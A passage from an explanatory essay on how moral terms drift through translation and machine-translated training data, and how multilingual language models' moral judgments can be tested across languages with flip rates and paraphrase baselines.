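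Skórski's first measure compares each post with its translation as a whole. A program called LaBSE turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they are in different languages. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of a post and its translation, their cosine similarity is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

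This equals 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean across all posts was 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs.

The second measure tests whether a simple classifier can still detect the moral labels. For each foundation, the classifier scores how likely a post is to carry that label. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen post with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen post without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Reddit posts, the AUROC for care was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish, and for authority it was 0.801 in English and 0.785 in Polish. The gap was typically about 0.01 to 0.02, and the largest was 0.047, for authority in tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter."

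This is good evidence that researchers can train a moral classifier on translated posts, but much weaker evidence that any particular moral word kept its meaning, because a single word has little effect on the embedding of a whole post. As a rough illustration, suppose an embedding were the average of 30 word vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another. Replacing one word with an unrelated one would reduce the similarity from 1 to 29/30, or about 0.97. LaBSE is more sophisticated than this, but the average translation scored only 0.89, so the effect of one wrong word would be hard to distinguish from the normal difference between English and Polish. LaBSE was also trained on pairs of translations, so it may give a high score to a conventional but inexact equivalent.

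The classifier can miss a different kind of error. Suppose the translator replaced "respect" with a Polish word for "obedience" in every post. The labels would still be those of the English annotators, so a classifier trained on the Polish posts would learn to associate "obedience" with authority. A consistent substitution like this, or like Lokakṣema's *xiao*, might not lower the AUROC at all. Detecting it would require Polish speakers to label the Polish posts, which Skórski leaves to future work.

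The similarity score, the main classifier and one of two further checks all use LaBSE embeddings, although Skórski describes all four as independent evidence. In the other check, Claude Sonnet reviewed samples of the translations and found no problems in 94.6% of them, but a model may well miss the kinds of errors it makes itself.

A manual review found errors that matter more for moral judgment. In one post, the writer asks whether it was wrong to sleep with a woman to break up a couple. The Polish translation uses a cruder verb, which makes the writer seem worse although the facts are the same. Skórski attributes the larger gap for authority to cultural differences in how Poles talk about authority. That may be right, but all of the posts were originally in English, and without Polish labels we can't distinguish cultural differences from ordinary loss in translation.

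### A hundred round trips

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested what happens when a model keeps translating its own output. They took 150 short English documents from each of three collections, consisting of news articles, book summaries and film scripts. Let d₀ be one of these documents and b another language. Each round translates the current English text into b and back again:

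dₜ = T(b→English)[ T(English→b)[ dₜ₋₁ ] ],  for t = 1, 2, …, 100

Here T is the translation that a model produces in the direction shown. The model sees only the latest text and never the original. To measure accuracy, another model splits the text into individual claims and checks each one against the original document. The score is the share of claims that the original supports, from 0 to 1. French did least damage overall and Thai the most. These are the average losses per round for the two models:

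| Collection | Llama, French | Llama, Thai | Mistral, French | Mistral, Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.038 |
| Books | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| Scripts | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.039 |

The losses cannot have continued at these rates for all 100 rounds, since 0.026 per round would add up to 2.6 on a scale that ends at 1. Much of the loss must come early, and in one experiment nearly all of it did. Each round of that experiment went through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, with a randomly chosen model at each step. The score fell to 0.054 after ten rounds and was only slightly lower, at 0.04, after a hundred. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that Thai does worse than French because the models saw less of it in training. But French is also much closer to English in grammar, script and vocabulary, and the experiment can't separate the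 two explanations.

They did not measure moral terms, but their own example includes a moral change, in which the party at fault becomes the victim. In the original news item, a court fines a lorry driver after slabs fall off his vehicle and wreck a passing car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus is fined because a large rock fell off it. After fifty rounds, the bus receives compensation because the rock hit it. After a hundred, a small car receives the compensation. The sum is still 50,000, though in dollars instead of pounds.

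Two precautions reduced the losses. One was lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. With almost no randomness, accuracy on a French chain fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. The other was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or change anything. The main models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current leading model would do.

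### Newer models on longer routes

Newer models do much better between widely used languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on translating 200 English texts along eight routes. Each route went through four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, before returning to English. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, passed 97% of the time on the three routes through well-resourced languages. It passed 59% of the time on the two routes that included languages with little training data, and only 40% on the route through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guaraní. The next-best model on that route, Gemma 4, passed 32% of the time, and several models almost never passed.

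A text can pass even if its moral meaning has changed. A judge model deducts one point for a minor error, five for a major error that changes the meaning, and 25 for a critical one, and a text passes if it keeps at least 80 points out of 100. A text with four major errors could therefore pass, and one of those errors might be "respect" turning into "filial piety." Informal language, including the slang people often use to blame each other, was the hardest category, with an average pass rate of 31% across all the models. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that the final text can be good even when an intermediate translation contains errors, such as the wrong level of politeness in Korean.

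Some chains let the model leave things out. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Gemini 3 Flash relay English texts through 100 steps. They told the model only to share the important parts with the next AI and did not ask for a translation. On average, about nine of the 26 details in a news article survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The town's name survived in every chain, but half of the hedges, such as "likely," disappeared after one step.

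Their other texts were closer to moral argument. One presented three views on data privacy and attributed each to people who held it. After 100 steps, an average of fewer than one of the three views remained, and only 59% of the final texts still acknowledged that every option had drawbacks. In texts that presented four arguments about a public dispute, the more persuasive arguments kept more of their content. Strong emotion also faded. The emotional intensity of an ecstatic post about a new job fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale.

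These results matter for chains that combine translation with summarizing, as when a news agency condenses a foreign report and another outlet translates the result. A reader of the translation might learn what happened and where, but not who condemned it or how strongly. The results don't apply directly to translation alone, since a faithful translator shouldn't drop a hedge just because it seems unimportant. The legend of Josaphat changed in a partly similar way. The prince and the palace survived better than the prince's reasons, but the tellers replaced those reasons, whereas the model mostly deleted material.

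### How long would a moral term survive?

No one measured how often a moral term keeps its meaning at each step in these experiments, so the rate used here is invented. If a translator keeps a term's meaning with probability 0.98 at each step, the steps are independent, and a lost meaning never returns, then the meaning survives n steps with probability 0.98ⁿ. That is about 0.90 after 5 steps and 0.36 after 50, so a translator who loses only 2% of meanings at each step would lose nearly two-thirds of them over 50 steps.

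Other assumptions that are just as compatible with a 98% success rate at the first step lead to very different results:

| Assumption | Surviving after 5 steps | Surviving after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every term has a 2% risk at each step | 90% | 36% |
| Half the terms have no risk and half have a 4% risk | 91% | 56% |
| Every term has a 2% risk, but a lost meaning has a 1% chance of returning at each later step | 91% | 48% |
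| All losses happen at the first step | 98% | 98% |

The first three assumptions give nearly the same results after five steps, but after fifty their results differ by up to 20 percentage points. Most translated text in a model's training data has presumably gone through only a few steps, so for that text the risk at each step matters more than which of the three assumptions is used.

Some evidence supports each of the alternatives. Saba and Skiena's *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) found that some sentences deteriorate quickly whatever system translates them, which supports the idea that some terms are at greater risk than others. A thin word such as "wrong" may keep its meaning through many more translations than a word such as *kuśala*. A lost meaning can also return, as when a back-translator sees "respect" and guesses from the context that the original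 word was *xiao*.

The last assumption is extreme, but Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) observed something like it in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. They treat repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, a process in which each state, here a sentence, depends only on the one before it. If the model always picks its most probable next word, the text usually reaches a fixed point, where it stops changing, or a short cycle. When they had a small Llama model repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue," it wrote "The story commences with a prologue," then "The narrative begins with a prologue," and then alternated between the two. The first round removed the word "we" for good, but later rounds lost nothing else of substance. A moral term that the model tends to use could persist indefinitely in such a cycle, while one that it tends to replace could be gone after the first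 round.

When a model chooses words with some randomness, the text keeps changing. GPT-4o mini was still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds of at least two-thirds of the chains of 500 rephrasings. A new sentence may mean the same as the one before it, but each change could lose some of the meaning.

Errors can also cause further errors, so the simple calculation is too optimistic. By the tenth round of the lorry story, the driver had disappeared, and it makes little sense to fine a bus. A translator trying to make sense of the damaged text may change the verdict to fit it. Similarly, if one translator turns a teacher into a father, the next has a good reason to turn respect into filial piety.

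Saba and Skiena found that quality fell fastest when different models took turns translating. When a single model did every translation, quality declined early and then leveled off. A single model tends to repeat its own choices, while each new model introduces different ones. Human translators who share a tradition may behave more like a single model. After a Georgian had made the prince a Christian, the Greek, Latin and Norse translators, who were also Christians, had no reason to change his motive again.

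## How translated moral language enters a model

A language model learns from originals and translations together, unlike a translator in a chain of translations, who works from the previous version. The effect of a mistranslated moral word therefore depends partly on how often the word also appears in native text in the training data. Translated text can enter during pretraining, mostly from web pages, and during post-training, when developers translate English examples of good answers into other languages.

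### Translated text on the web

The best-known measurement uses web pages collected between December 2017 and February 2020, before chatbots were common. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from sentences that a program had paired across languages because their embeddings were similar. It joins the pairs into groups, so that "hello," the Spanish "hola" and the Portuguese "olá" form a group of three. The groups contain 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1% of those sentences belong to groups of three or more languages. That percentage covers only sentences that have a translation, not the whole web. In the underlying web data, 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French sentences had a counterpart in another language, which may be either the original or the translation.

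The larger groups were probably machine-translated. Translations in groups of eight or more languages scored about six points lower on an automatic quality scale than those in groups of two. These groups were also most common in languages with little text online. In the ten languages with the most data, a sentence with a translation belonged to a group of four languages on average, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages that translation systems cover.

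The topics of these pages matter for moral language. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic, and "conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5% of the sentences in groups of two to 40.1% in the largest groups. Thompson and colleagues looked up a sample from the largest groups and found that most came from low-effort articles on topics such as being taken more seriously at work, being careful about your choices or deciding to be happy. The articles seemed to have been written in English and then translated in bulk to earn advertising money. Much of the online advice about how to live in a smaller language may therefore be translated from low-effort English articles, which presumably discuss self-respect more than duties to parents.

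*MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) audited the Yiddish part of mC4, an older multilingual training corpus, and found a similar pattern. Only 42.2% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% were machine translations, and another 21.9% were Hebrew pages that a program had mislabeled as Yiddish. The audit identified translations mainly by web addresses that showed a page was one of many automatic versions of the same site, so it would have missed machine translations that people posted without labeling them.

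Human readers are not a reliable check either. In *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), speakers of 23 languages read random samples from a web corpus of 30 trillion tokens and marked documents that seemed unnatural. These included very obvious machine translation, as well as keyword lists and boilerplate. The estimated share of unnatural documents was 24–30% for Czech, 13–23% for Japanese, 5–13% for German and 0–5% for English. But one Czech reader marked 34% of the documents and another only 1%, so the Czech figure depends heavily on who was reading.

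Good machine translation is especially hard to detect. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, three leading models of 2025, could tell if a person or a machine had translated a sentence. Without labeled examples, the models caught between 14% and 30% of the machine translations in English and nearly 60% in Spanish. With six labeled examples, the Spanish figure fell to about 35%. Smaller classifiers trained for the task did well on familiar translation systems and much worse on new ones.

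It is therefore unclear how much of today's web text is translated, and estimates based on detection are probably too low. The translations that escape detection may matter most for moral vocabulary. A fluent sentence that translates "respectful" as "filial" looks like ordinary text, so it is harder for a developer to filter out than a garbled one.

### Translating training data on purpose

Some developers deliberately add translated text because many languages have too little native text to train a good model. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. The translated corpus was larger than HPLT 3.0 in 19 of the 24 languages they compared. It has 182 times as many tokens in Maltese and 153 times as many in Irish, but HPLT 3.0 has five to six times as many in German and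 Spanish.

To test the data, they trained models with about two billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated or native text. Averaged over five languages, including Danish and Italian, the models trained on translated text matched the native-text score after 28 billion tokens and finished about 15% ahead. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation, because the English documents came from a different source with different quality filters. Native text did better on Norwegian tests of idioms and local knowledge. Nobody tested moral vocabulary, but the use of thick moral words depends on local custom, so they probably behave more like idioms than like the exam questions in standard benchmarks.

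Translation preserves the names, places and cultural assumptions in the English documents, as Idahl and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn the Maltese word for "loyal" largely from American articles about loyal customers. The translation systems that cover all 36 languages also work one sentence at a time, so they can't use an earlier sentence about a customer or a cousin to determine which kind of loyalty the writer means.

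Other developers add smaller or unstated amounts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, reports that multilingual text makes up roughly 7% of the pretraining data. It lists translated questions and answers among the sources for French, Arabic, Russian, Chinese and several other languages. But it gives only one total for each language, so the translated share is unknown.

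### Instructions, preferences and values

English dominates post-training even more. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (*Multi-SFT*, 2026) describe existing collections of example answers as overwhelmingly English-centric. They built a multilingual collection of about 503,000 examples in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. They translated English examples for tasks such as answering questions and rewriting text. For conversation, safety and instructions with strict formal requirements, they judged translation insufficient and had other models write new examples.

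The new examples still depend partly on English. To make safety examples in German and Italian, the team gave a model harmful English questions and asked it to use them as a basis for culturally appropriate ones. The same model then wrote safe answers, and people reviewed and corrected the results. For everyday conversations, the team replicated the method behind an English dataset, which starts from a database of common-sense facts about social life, and replaced the American characters' names with local ones. A quarrel between Giulia and Marco may therefore still follow American ideas about when a friend owes an apology. The process also resembles a translation chain, because the next model learns Italian words of blame and apology from the previous model's Italian.

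The effect of translated data depends on the training method. *CroCo* (2026) compared English and translated data for post-training EuroLLM-9B, a European model, in six languages. Translated data did worse than English data when the model learned by imitating example answers. Its Italian score fell by 7.6 with translated examples and by 4.7 with English ones. But when the model learned from pairs of a better and a worse answer, translated data did better in at least four of the six languages. The paper's proposed explanation is that translation adds noise to both answers, so the difference between them remains informative.

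A changed moral word does not always cancel out in this way. Suppose the better answer advises a daughter to respect her father's wishes and the worse one tells her to ignore him. If the translator translates "respect" as "obey," the error is only in the better answer, and the model learns to recommend obedience.

Developers may also train a model to follow a written statement of values. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes a charter of eleven articles covering matters such as respectful communication, preventing harm and human agency. Another model, Qwen3-32B, received the whole charter and rated possible answers to 72,698 prompts on controversial topics, using a scale of 1 to 9 for how well each answer followed the charter. Training then favored the answers with high ratings. The earlier supervised training used roughly four million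 examples in many languages, but only 226 of them were about the charter.

The report prints the charter and the instructions to the judge in English. Its section on the controversial prompts names the datasets they came from but not their languages. In a survey of Swiss residents, an average of 97% of those who had an opinion agreed with the articles. This supports the principles, but it doesn't show that they mean the same thing in each of Switzerland's four national languages, none of which is English. If an answer is in German, the judge has to assess it against an English standard of respect. No person translates the charter, so the result depends on the connections between English and German that the judge learned in training.

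### A word with 700 translated uses and 300 native ones

An invented example shows what a model might learn from a mixture of translated and native text. Suppose a language has a word, *tavi*, that native speakers use mainly for the respect children show their parents. It occurs 1,000 times in the training text. Native writers account for 300 of these uses, of which 270, or 90%, concern parents. The other 700 are in machine translations from English, where *tavi* stands for "respect" of any kind, and only 70 of them, or 10%, concern parents. If the model learned nothing but overall frequencies, it would connect *tavi* with parents with probability

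(300 × 0.90 + 700 × 0.10) / 1,000 = 0.34

Neither native writers nor translators use *tavi* in this mixed sense. A native speaker who hears that a man lacks *tavi* infers that he neglects his parents, while a reader of translations infers that he is rude to people. The mixed sense doesn't support either inference well. It is still praise, so testing only whether the model treats *tavi* as good or bad would not reveal the problem.

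Real models also use context. Suppose 80% of the native uses but only 10% of the translated ones are in stories set in a village, and that, within each group, the setting makes no difference to whether *tavi* concerns parents. The model then sees the word in a village 240 times in native text and 70 times in translations:

| Context | Native uses | Translated uses | Probability that *tavi* concerns parents |
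|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 240 | 70 | 0.72 |
| Anywhere else | 60 | 630 | 0.17 |
| All uses | 300 | 700 | 0.34 |

A model can therefore keep something close to both senses and use one or the other depending on the surrounding text. But a question about an office or a school would mostly lead it to use the translated sense, even if a native speaker asked it.

Developers partly control the proportions. They often repeat good sources, such as books, several times in training. If they showed the model the native texts three times, the overall probability would rise from 0.34 to 0.55. Adding translations would lower it. If translated uses outnumbered native ones by 182 to 1, as the tokens do in the Maltese comparison, the probability would fall to about 0.10, even with all the native texts still in the training data.

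### Shared concepts and local associations

A multilingual model also connects *tavi* with "respect", and so with what it learned from English, which the example leaves out. Researchers can partly observe such connections inside the model. A model processes text in a series of layers, then converts the output of the last layer into probabilities for the next token. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues applied this conversion to the middle layers of Llama 2 models. The middle layers often gave the English word for the answer a higher probability, and later layers switched to the word in the required language.

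In 2025, Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar found a similar pattern in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, particularly for the words that carry most of a sentence's meaning. According to the summary in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026), the effect was stronger in models with less diverse pretraining. Wendler and colleagues preferred to describe a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, which would not require the model to translate everything into English.

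Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) supports the idea that models share concepts across languages. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features, such as those for smallness and opposites, were active in all three languages, while other features controlled the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym," the model gave a word for "small" or "little" in each language. But while speakers of these languages largely agree about what is small, they may not agree about what is disrespectful.

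In 2024, Shaoyang Xu and colleagues searched three families of models for internal directions corresponding to seven kinds of moral and social values, in 16 languages. They found such directions in many languages, but not consistently. Directions transferred better from languages with much training data to languages with less than the other way around. Those models are now old. Even a direction that works in two languages may show only rough agreement between them. American and Chinese students in the surveys of "immoral" and *bu daode* all condemned stealing but disagreed about loud talking, so a direction that separated theft from honesty would work in both languages without capturing that disagreement.

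Behavioral evidence also suggests that language brings its own associations. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five models 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. The requests didn't mention any culture. They translated the answers into English and asked a judge model which culture each reflected. The judge matched most answers to a culture associated with the original language. In another experiment, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on more than 750 questions about local customs varied significantly with the language of the questions. Adding random strings of characters to the questions did not cause comparable variation.

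The experiment doesn't show that the models have separate moral concepts. The requests were not mainly about morality, and a judge may recognize an Indian answer from a reference to rupees. A model could also have one concept of a good parent and still give different examples in Hindi and English. Jain and Chopra did not look inside the models, so their results are compatible with mostly shared concepts whose associations are mostly specific to each language. But people draw inferences from a thick moral term partly through its associations. If the answer in one language describes a good son as sending his parents money every month, and the answer in another describes him as calling them every week, a reader will learn different duties.

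Models' writing sometimes resembles translated text. Valentini and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish human translations from original writing using features such as the frequency of common words. In German, for example, native writers use *auch* ("also") more often, while *äußerst* ("extremely") is more typical of translations. The classifier labeled 60.2% of the German passages from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37.6% of those from Llama 3.3 as translated, although both models had written directly in German. A native speaker who read a small sample did not label any of Gemini's sentences as translated. The models mostly avoided conspicuous words such as *äußerst* but resembled translations in frequencies that readers hardly notice.

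This could happen because the models work out their answers in a form close to English, or because they imitate translated text in their training data. The study can't separate these causes. Greek and Pashto passages looked less translated than German and Spanish ones, and Valentini and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen fewer translations in Greek and Pashto. This explanation fits poorly with the finding that machine translation is especially common in smaller languages. The Pashto classifier was also less accurate, at 87.5% compared with over 99% for the others.

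### Tracing answers to their sources

Another approach is to search a model's training data for the wording of its answers. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2, whose training data are public, in *One Model, Many Morals*, a study mainly of how moral judgments differ between six languages. They used OLMoTrace, which looks for phrases in an answer that appear word for word in the training text. They traced 26,382 English answers to moral questions, 6,072 Chinese answers, and 970 answers in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

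About 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers matched the training text word for word, and overlap was similarly low in the other languages. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its final decision. Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same overlap. These results are evidence against the idea that the model recites memorized verdicts. However, the researchers had set the tool to cap the density of matches at 0.05, which may have kept the overlap low.

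Low overlap doesn't show that translated text had little influence. A model could learn a broader sense of *tavi* from 700 translated sentences and use the word that way in new sentences, which a search for exact phrases would miss.

The sources of the matching phrases differed by language. More than 90% of the matching documents for English answers came from DCLM, a large web crawl. The share was 72–78% for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about 51% for Chinese and only 18% for Russian. Chinese answers matched StarCoder, a collection of computer code, much more often than English answers. Russian answers had a larger share of matches from the later stages of training.

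About 97% of the web sources for English answers were in English. The same-language share was 89% for Chinese answers and 85% for Spanish answers, and the match was even closer for Arabic, Hindi and Russian. This is roughly what the method should produce, since a Chinese phrase can only match a document that contains it. If the model learned something from an English essay and later expressed it in Chinese, the search could not find the connection. A Spanish page also counts as a Spanish source even if a machine translated it from English.

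A few results do suggest English influence. The ten web pages that most often matched Arabic and Hindi answers were mostly in English, though the matches may partly reflect English labels in the answers rather than their moral content. Farid and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment. OLMo 2 learned mostly from English text, so a model with more multilingual training might draw on different sources.

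### A translated canon and a training corpus

Lokakṣema's readers had only his version, whereas a model learns *xiao* from a mix of originals, translations and native Chinese text. The proportions depend on what the developers collected, and no single translator chooses the terms.

A rare substitution has little effect in a large corpus, which weakens the lesson that one early choice can determine what later readers understand. The danger is greater when a machine makes the same substitution in millions of documents. Lokakṣema influenced Chinese Buddhism because readers treated his version as scripture, whereas a translation system can influence a model simply by producing a lot of text.

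Retranslation is also a weaker remedy for language models than it was for Buddhist readers. Kumārajīva's versions could correct earlier ones because people read and recited his instead. When someone posts a better translation online, the older ones usually stay there, and the model learns from all of them. The new version changes what the model learns only a little unless developers remove the old text or give the new one more weight.

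Pretraining has no close equivalent to the Tibetan court's method, because nobody can decree how "respect" is translated across the web. A corpus such as *MultiSynt/MT* comes closest, since a few systems translate every document, but nobody decides how to translate each moral term and records the reasons, as the Tibetan scholars did. Post-training offers more control. The Swiss charter defines a good answer for a judge model, somewhat as the Tibetan glossary defined a good term for translators, but the charter doesn't give equivalents for its terms in other languages.

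The long translation chains of the past are a less useful guide to the translated web. The Josaphat legend reached medieval readers through several successive translations, but much of the translated web seems to consist of separate translations from English, so their errors don't accumulate. They do all depend on what English writers cover. If those writers rarely discuss what a grown son owes his mother, the subject will rarely appear in translations into 36 languages, however accurate they are.

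The older lessons still apply to languages with very little text online. In Oepen and colleagues' corpus, biblical websites supply more than half of the documents for up to 25 languages, many of them African. A model that learns such a language from this corpus is closer to the position of Lokakṣema's readers, because translators chose many of the moral words in its training text and little native writing balances them. If a missionary once translated "sin" with a local word for breaking a taboo, the model may learn that word mostly from the Bible.

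## How to test a model's moral judgments across languages

A model's training data can suggest where its moral vocabulary came from, but the only way to learn how it judges a case is to ask it. The simplest test presents the same case in two languages and checks whether the verdict changes. A good test also separates the possible causes of a change, which include the language itself, alterations the translator made to the story, the model's sensitivity to any change of wording, and chance.

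### A procedure in five steps

1. Collect cases that people originally wrote in several languages.
2. Translate each case into the other languages, back-translate it, and ask bilingual readers to correct any mismatch.
3. Reword each case within one language without changing the facts.
4. Put every version to the model many times, with the same instructions and the same possible answers.
5. Count how often the verdict changes between languages, and subtract how often it changes between wordings in a single language.

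If every case starts in English, the test covers only conflicts that English speakers thought worth writing down. It might include a quarrel about splitting a restaurant bill but not one about who pays for a grandmother's funeral. Writing the original cases in several languages also helps explain why a model's judgments differ between languages. Suppose a tester translates English cases into Polish and Polish cases into English. If the model is stricter in Polish on both sets, the language is the likely cause. If it is stricter on the translated version in both sets, the style of translated text is a better explanation.

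Researchers often do little to check their translations. *Geometry of Values* (2026) translated English dilemmas into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese with Google Translate and checked a small sample through back-translation and native speakers. The paper acknowledges that this tests robustness to a change of language, not whether a case has the same moral meaning in another culture. A perfectly translated story about moving an elderly father into a nursing home could still shock Hindi readers more than English ones. Bilingual readers should therefore assess whether the two versions describe the same facts and whether speakers of each language would consider the act equally serious. If they would not, a change of verdict may be reasonable, and the tester should count those cases separately.

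If a tester ends a case by asking whether the act is "immoral" in English and *bu daode* in Chinese, the answers may differ because the two words differ in meaning. Many Beijing students in Buchtel and colleagues' survey called killing wrong but not *bu daode*, so it is safer to ask what the person should have done. The tester should also control which language the model reasons in, since Li and colleagues found that this affects verdicts separately from the language of the case.

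### Counting flips

The flip rate between two versions of a set of cases is the share of cases on which the model's verdict differs:

flip rate = (cases with different verdicts) / (all cases)

The paraphrase baseline is the flip rate between two wordings in one language. The number of interest is the difference:

excess flips = cross-language flip rate − paraphrase baseline

Suppose a model judges 200 cases in English, in reworded English and in Polish. These are invented results, all compared with the verdicts on the original English:

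| | Different verdict in Polish | Same verdict in Polish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different verdict when reworded | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Same verdict when reworded | 32 | 146 | 178 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The cross-language flip rate is 23% (46/200), and the paraphrase baseline is 11% (22/200). The excess is 12 percentage points, or 24 cases. Reporting only the 23% would make the effect of language look nearly double what the evidence supports.

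The excess is also uncertain, because a different set of 200 cases would give a somewhat different result. Only the 32 cases that flipped in Polish alone and the 8 that flipped in reworded English alone affect the excess. The standard error of the excess is √(32 + 8 − 24²/200) / 200, or about 3 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 6 to 18 points. With 50 cases in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0 to 24 points, and the tester could hardly rule out that language made no difference.

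The direction of the flips matters too. If 38 of the 46 flipped verdicts go from "not wrong" to "wrong" and only 8 go the other way, the model is stricter in Polish. That looks like calibration drift, especially if the flipped cases were borderline in English. If the new "wrong" verdicts nearly all concern children who ignore their parents, value drift is more likely. Asking for a blame score as well as a verdict helps to distinguish the two, because the tester can then check whether the cases rank in the same order in both languages.

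Repeated sampling matters most for close cases. Suppose the model calls an act wrong in 60% of its answers in both English and Polish. A tester who takes one answer in each language will get different verdicts 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), even though language makes no difference. Taking the most common of 25 answers in each language reduces this only to about 26%. It is better to compare the percentage of "wrong" answers in each language.

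### How much wording alone can change

The best guide to the size of the baseline comes from a study in English. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was to blame. When the researchers ran the unchanged posts three times, the models failed to give the same verdict every time on an average of 8.3% of them. The researchers then changed either the post or the way they asked for a verdict:

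| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather | 7.5% |
| Retelling in the first person, without the forum's stock phrases | 21.3% |
| Retelling in the third person | 27.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system message, where developers put standing instructions | 22.5% |
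| Giving no instructions and inferring the verdict from the model's advice | 55.0% |

The small edits made no more difference than running the same post again, but the retellings made a large one. The result can therefore depend on the choice of baseline. A 23% flip rate between English and Polish would be 15.5 points higher than the rate for the small edits but less than 2 points higher than the rate for the first-person retelling. The retelling is probably the fairer comparison for these posts, since a Polish translator would also have to replace the forum's stock phrases.

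The rewording should generally change the text about as much as the translation does. The back-translation from step 2 is a convenient choice. If the model judges the back-translation the same way it judged the Polish text, the translator's wording is a more likely cause of the difference in judgments than the Polish language. This method fails if the back-translator corrected the translator's mistakes.

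Verdicts that blamed nobody also flipped several times as often as verdicts that blamed the other person. A test made up of hard dilemmas will therefore produce many flips whatever the tester changes, so a baseline flip rate from one set of cases can't be subtracted from the flip rate on another.

### Testing a word instead of a verdict

All of this tests verdicts. A model could give the same verdicts in Chinese and English and still use *xiao* as if it meant "respect." To find out, the tester has to ask about the word, and each of the four comparisons used earlier for translations suggests a probe:

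| Comparison | Probe |
|---|---|
| Cases | Show the model 26 kinds of behavior and ask which are *bu daode*, which are wrong but not *bu daode*, and which are not wrong. Repeat in English with "immoral." |
| Inferences | Say only that a stranger did something *bu daode*, and ask how likely it is that somebody got hurt. |
| Rank | Describe people who can be either *xiao* or honest but not both, and ask which they should choose. Repeat with other values in place of honesty. |
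| Action | Describe a job applicant, then add that a former colleague called him *bu daode*, and see how much less often the model recommends hiring him. |

For *bu daode*, the model's answers to the first two probes can be compared with people's answers in Buchtel and colleagues' surveys. A model that follows Beijing usage should apply the word to littering more readily than to killing, and should not take it to imply that anyone was harmed. If the model's answers in Chinese match those of Americans instead, it is probably using *bu daode* to mean what "immoral" means in English.

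A tester can also isolate a word's effect by changing only that word within one language. The model could read a Chinese story in which a student shows his teacher *xiao*, then the same story with *gongjing*, an ordinary word for respect. If it gives the student the same advice about his duties in both versions, it is not drawing the inferences a Chinese reader would draw from *xiao*.

The closest existing test is *Same Values, Different Languages?* by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who built dilemmas around twelve Chinese social values, including harmony, patriotism and integrity. They took topics from the newspaper *People's Daily* and had a model write the dilemmas in Chinese. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds one of these values and one that sacrifices it, typically for personal or short-term gain. Reviewers kept 14,400 dilemmas, which the team translated into English, Japanese,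 Russian, Arabic and Spanish with human checks. The team tested four open models on part of the collection, asking among other things how strongly each model agreed with the action that upheld the value.

Mistral-7B's average agreement score was 64 in Chinese but between 80 and 91 in English, Japanese and Russian. Qwen3-8B, which was trained on much more Chinese, scored between 89 and 94 in all four languages. Mistral's low score in Chinese, the language of the original dilemmas, is more likely to reflect weak Chinese than disagreement with Chinese values. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a model can choose helping a neighbor over making a quick profit without having learned anything particular about the Chinese word for "friendliness." The dilemmas test whether a model acts as the value requires, but a test of the word itself would have to show that using it changes the model's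 answers.

### Trolley cases in 107 languages

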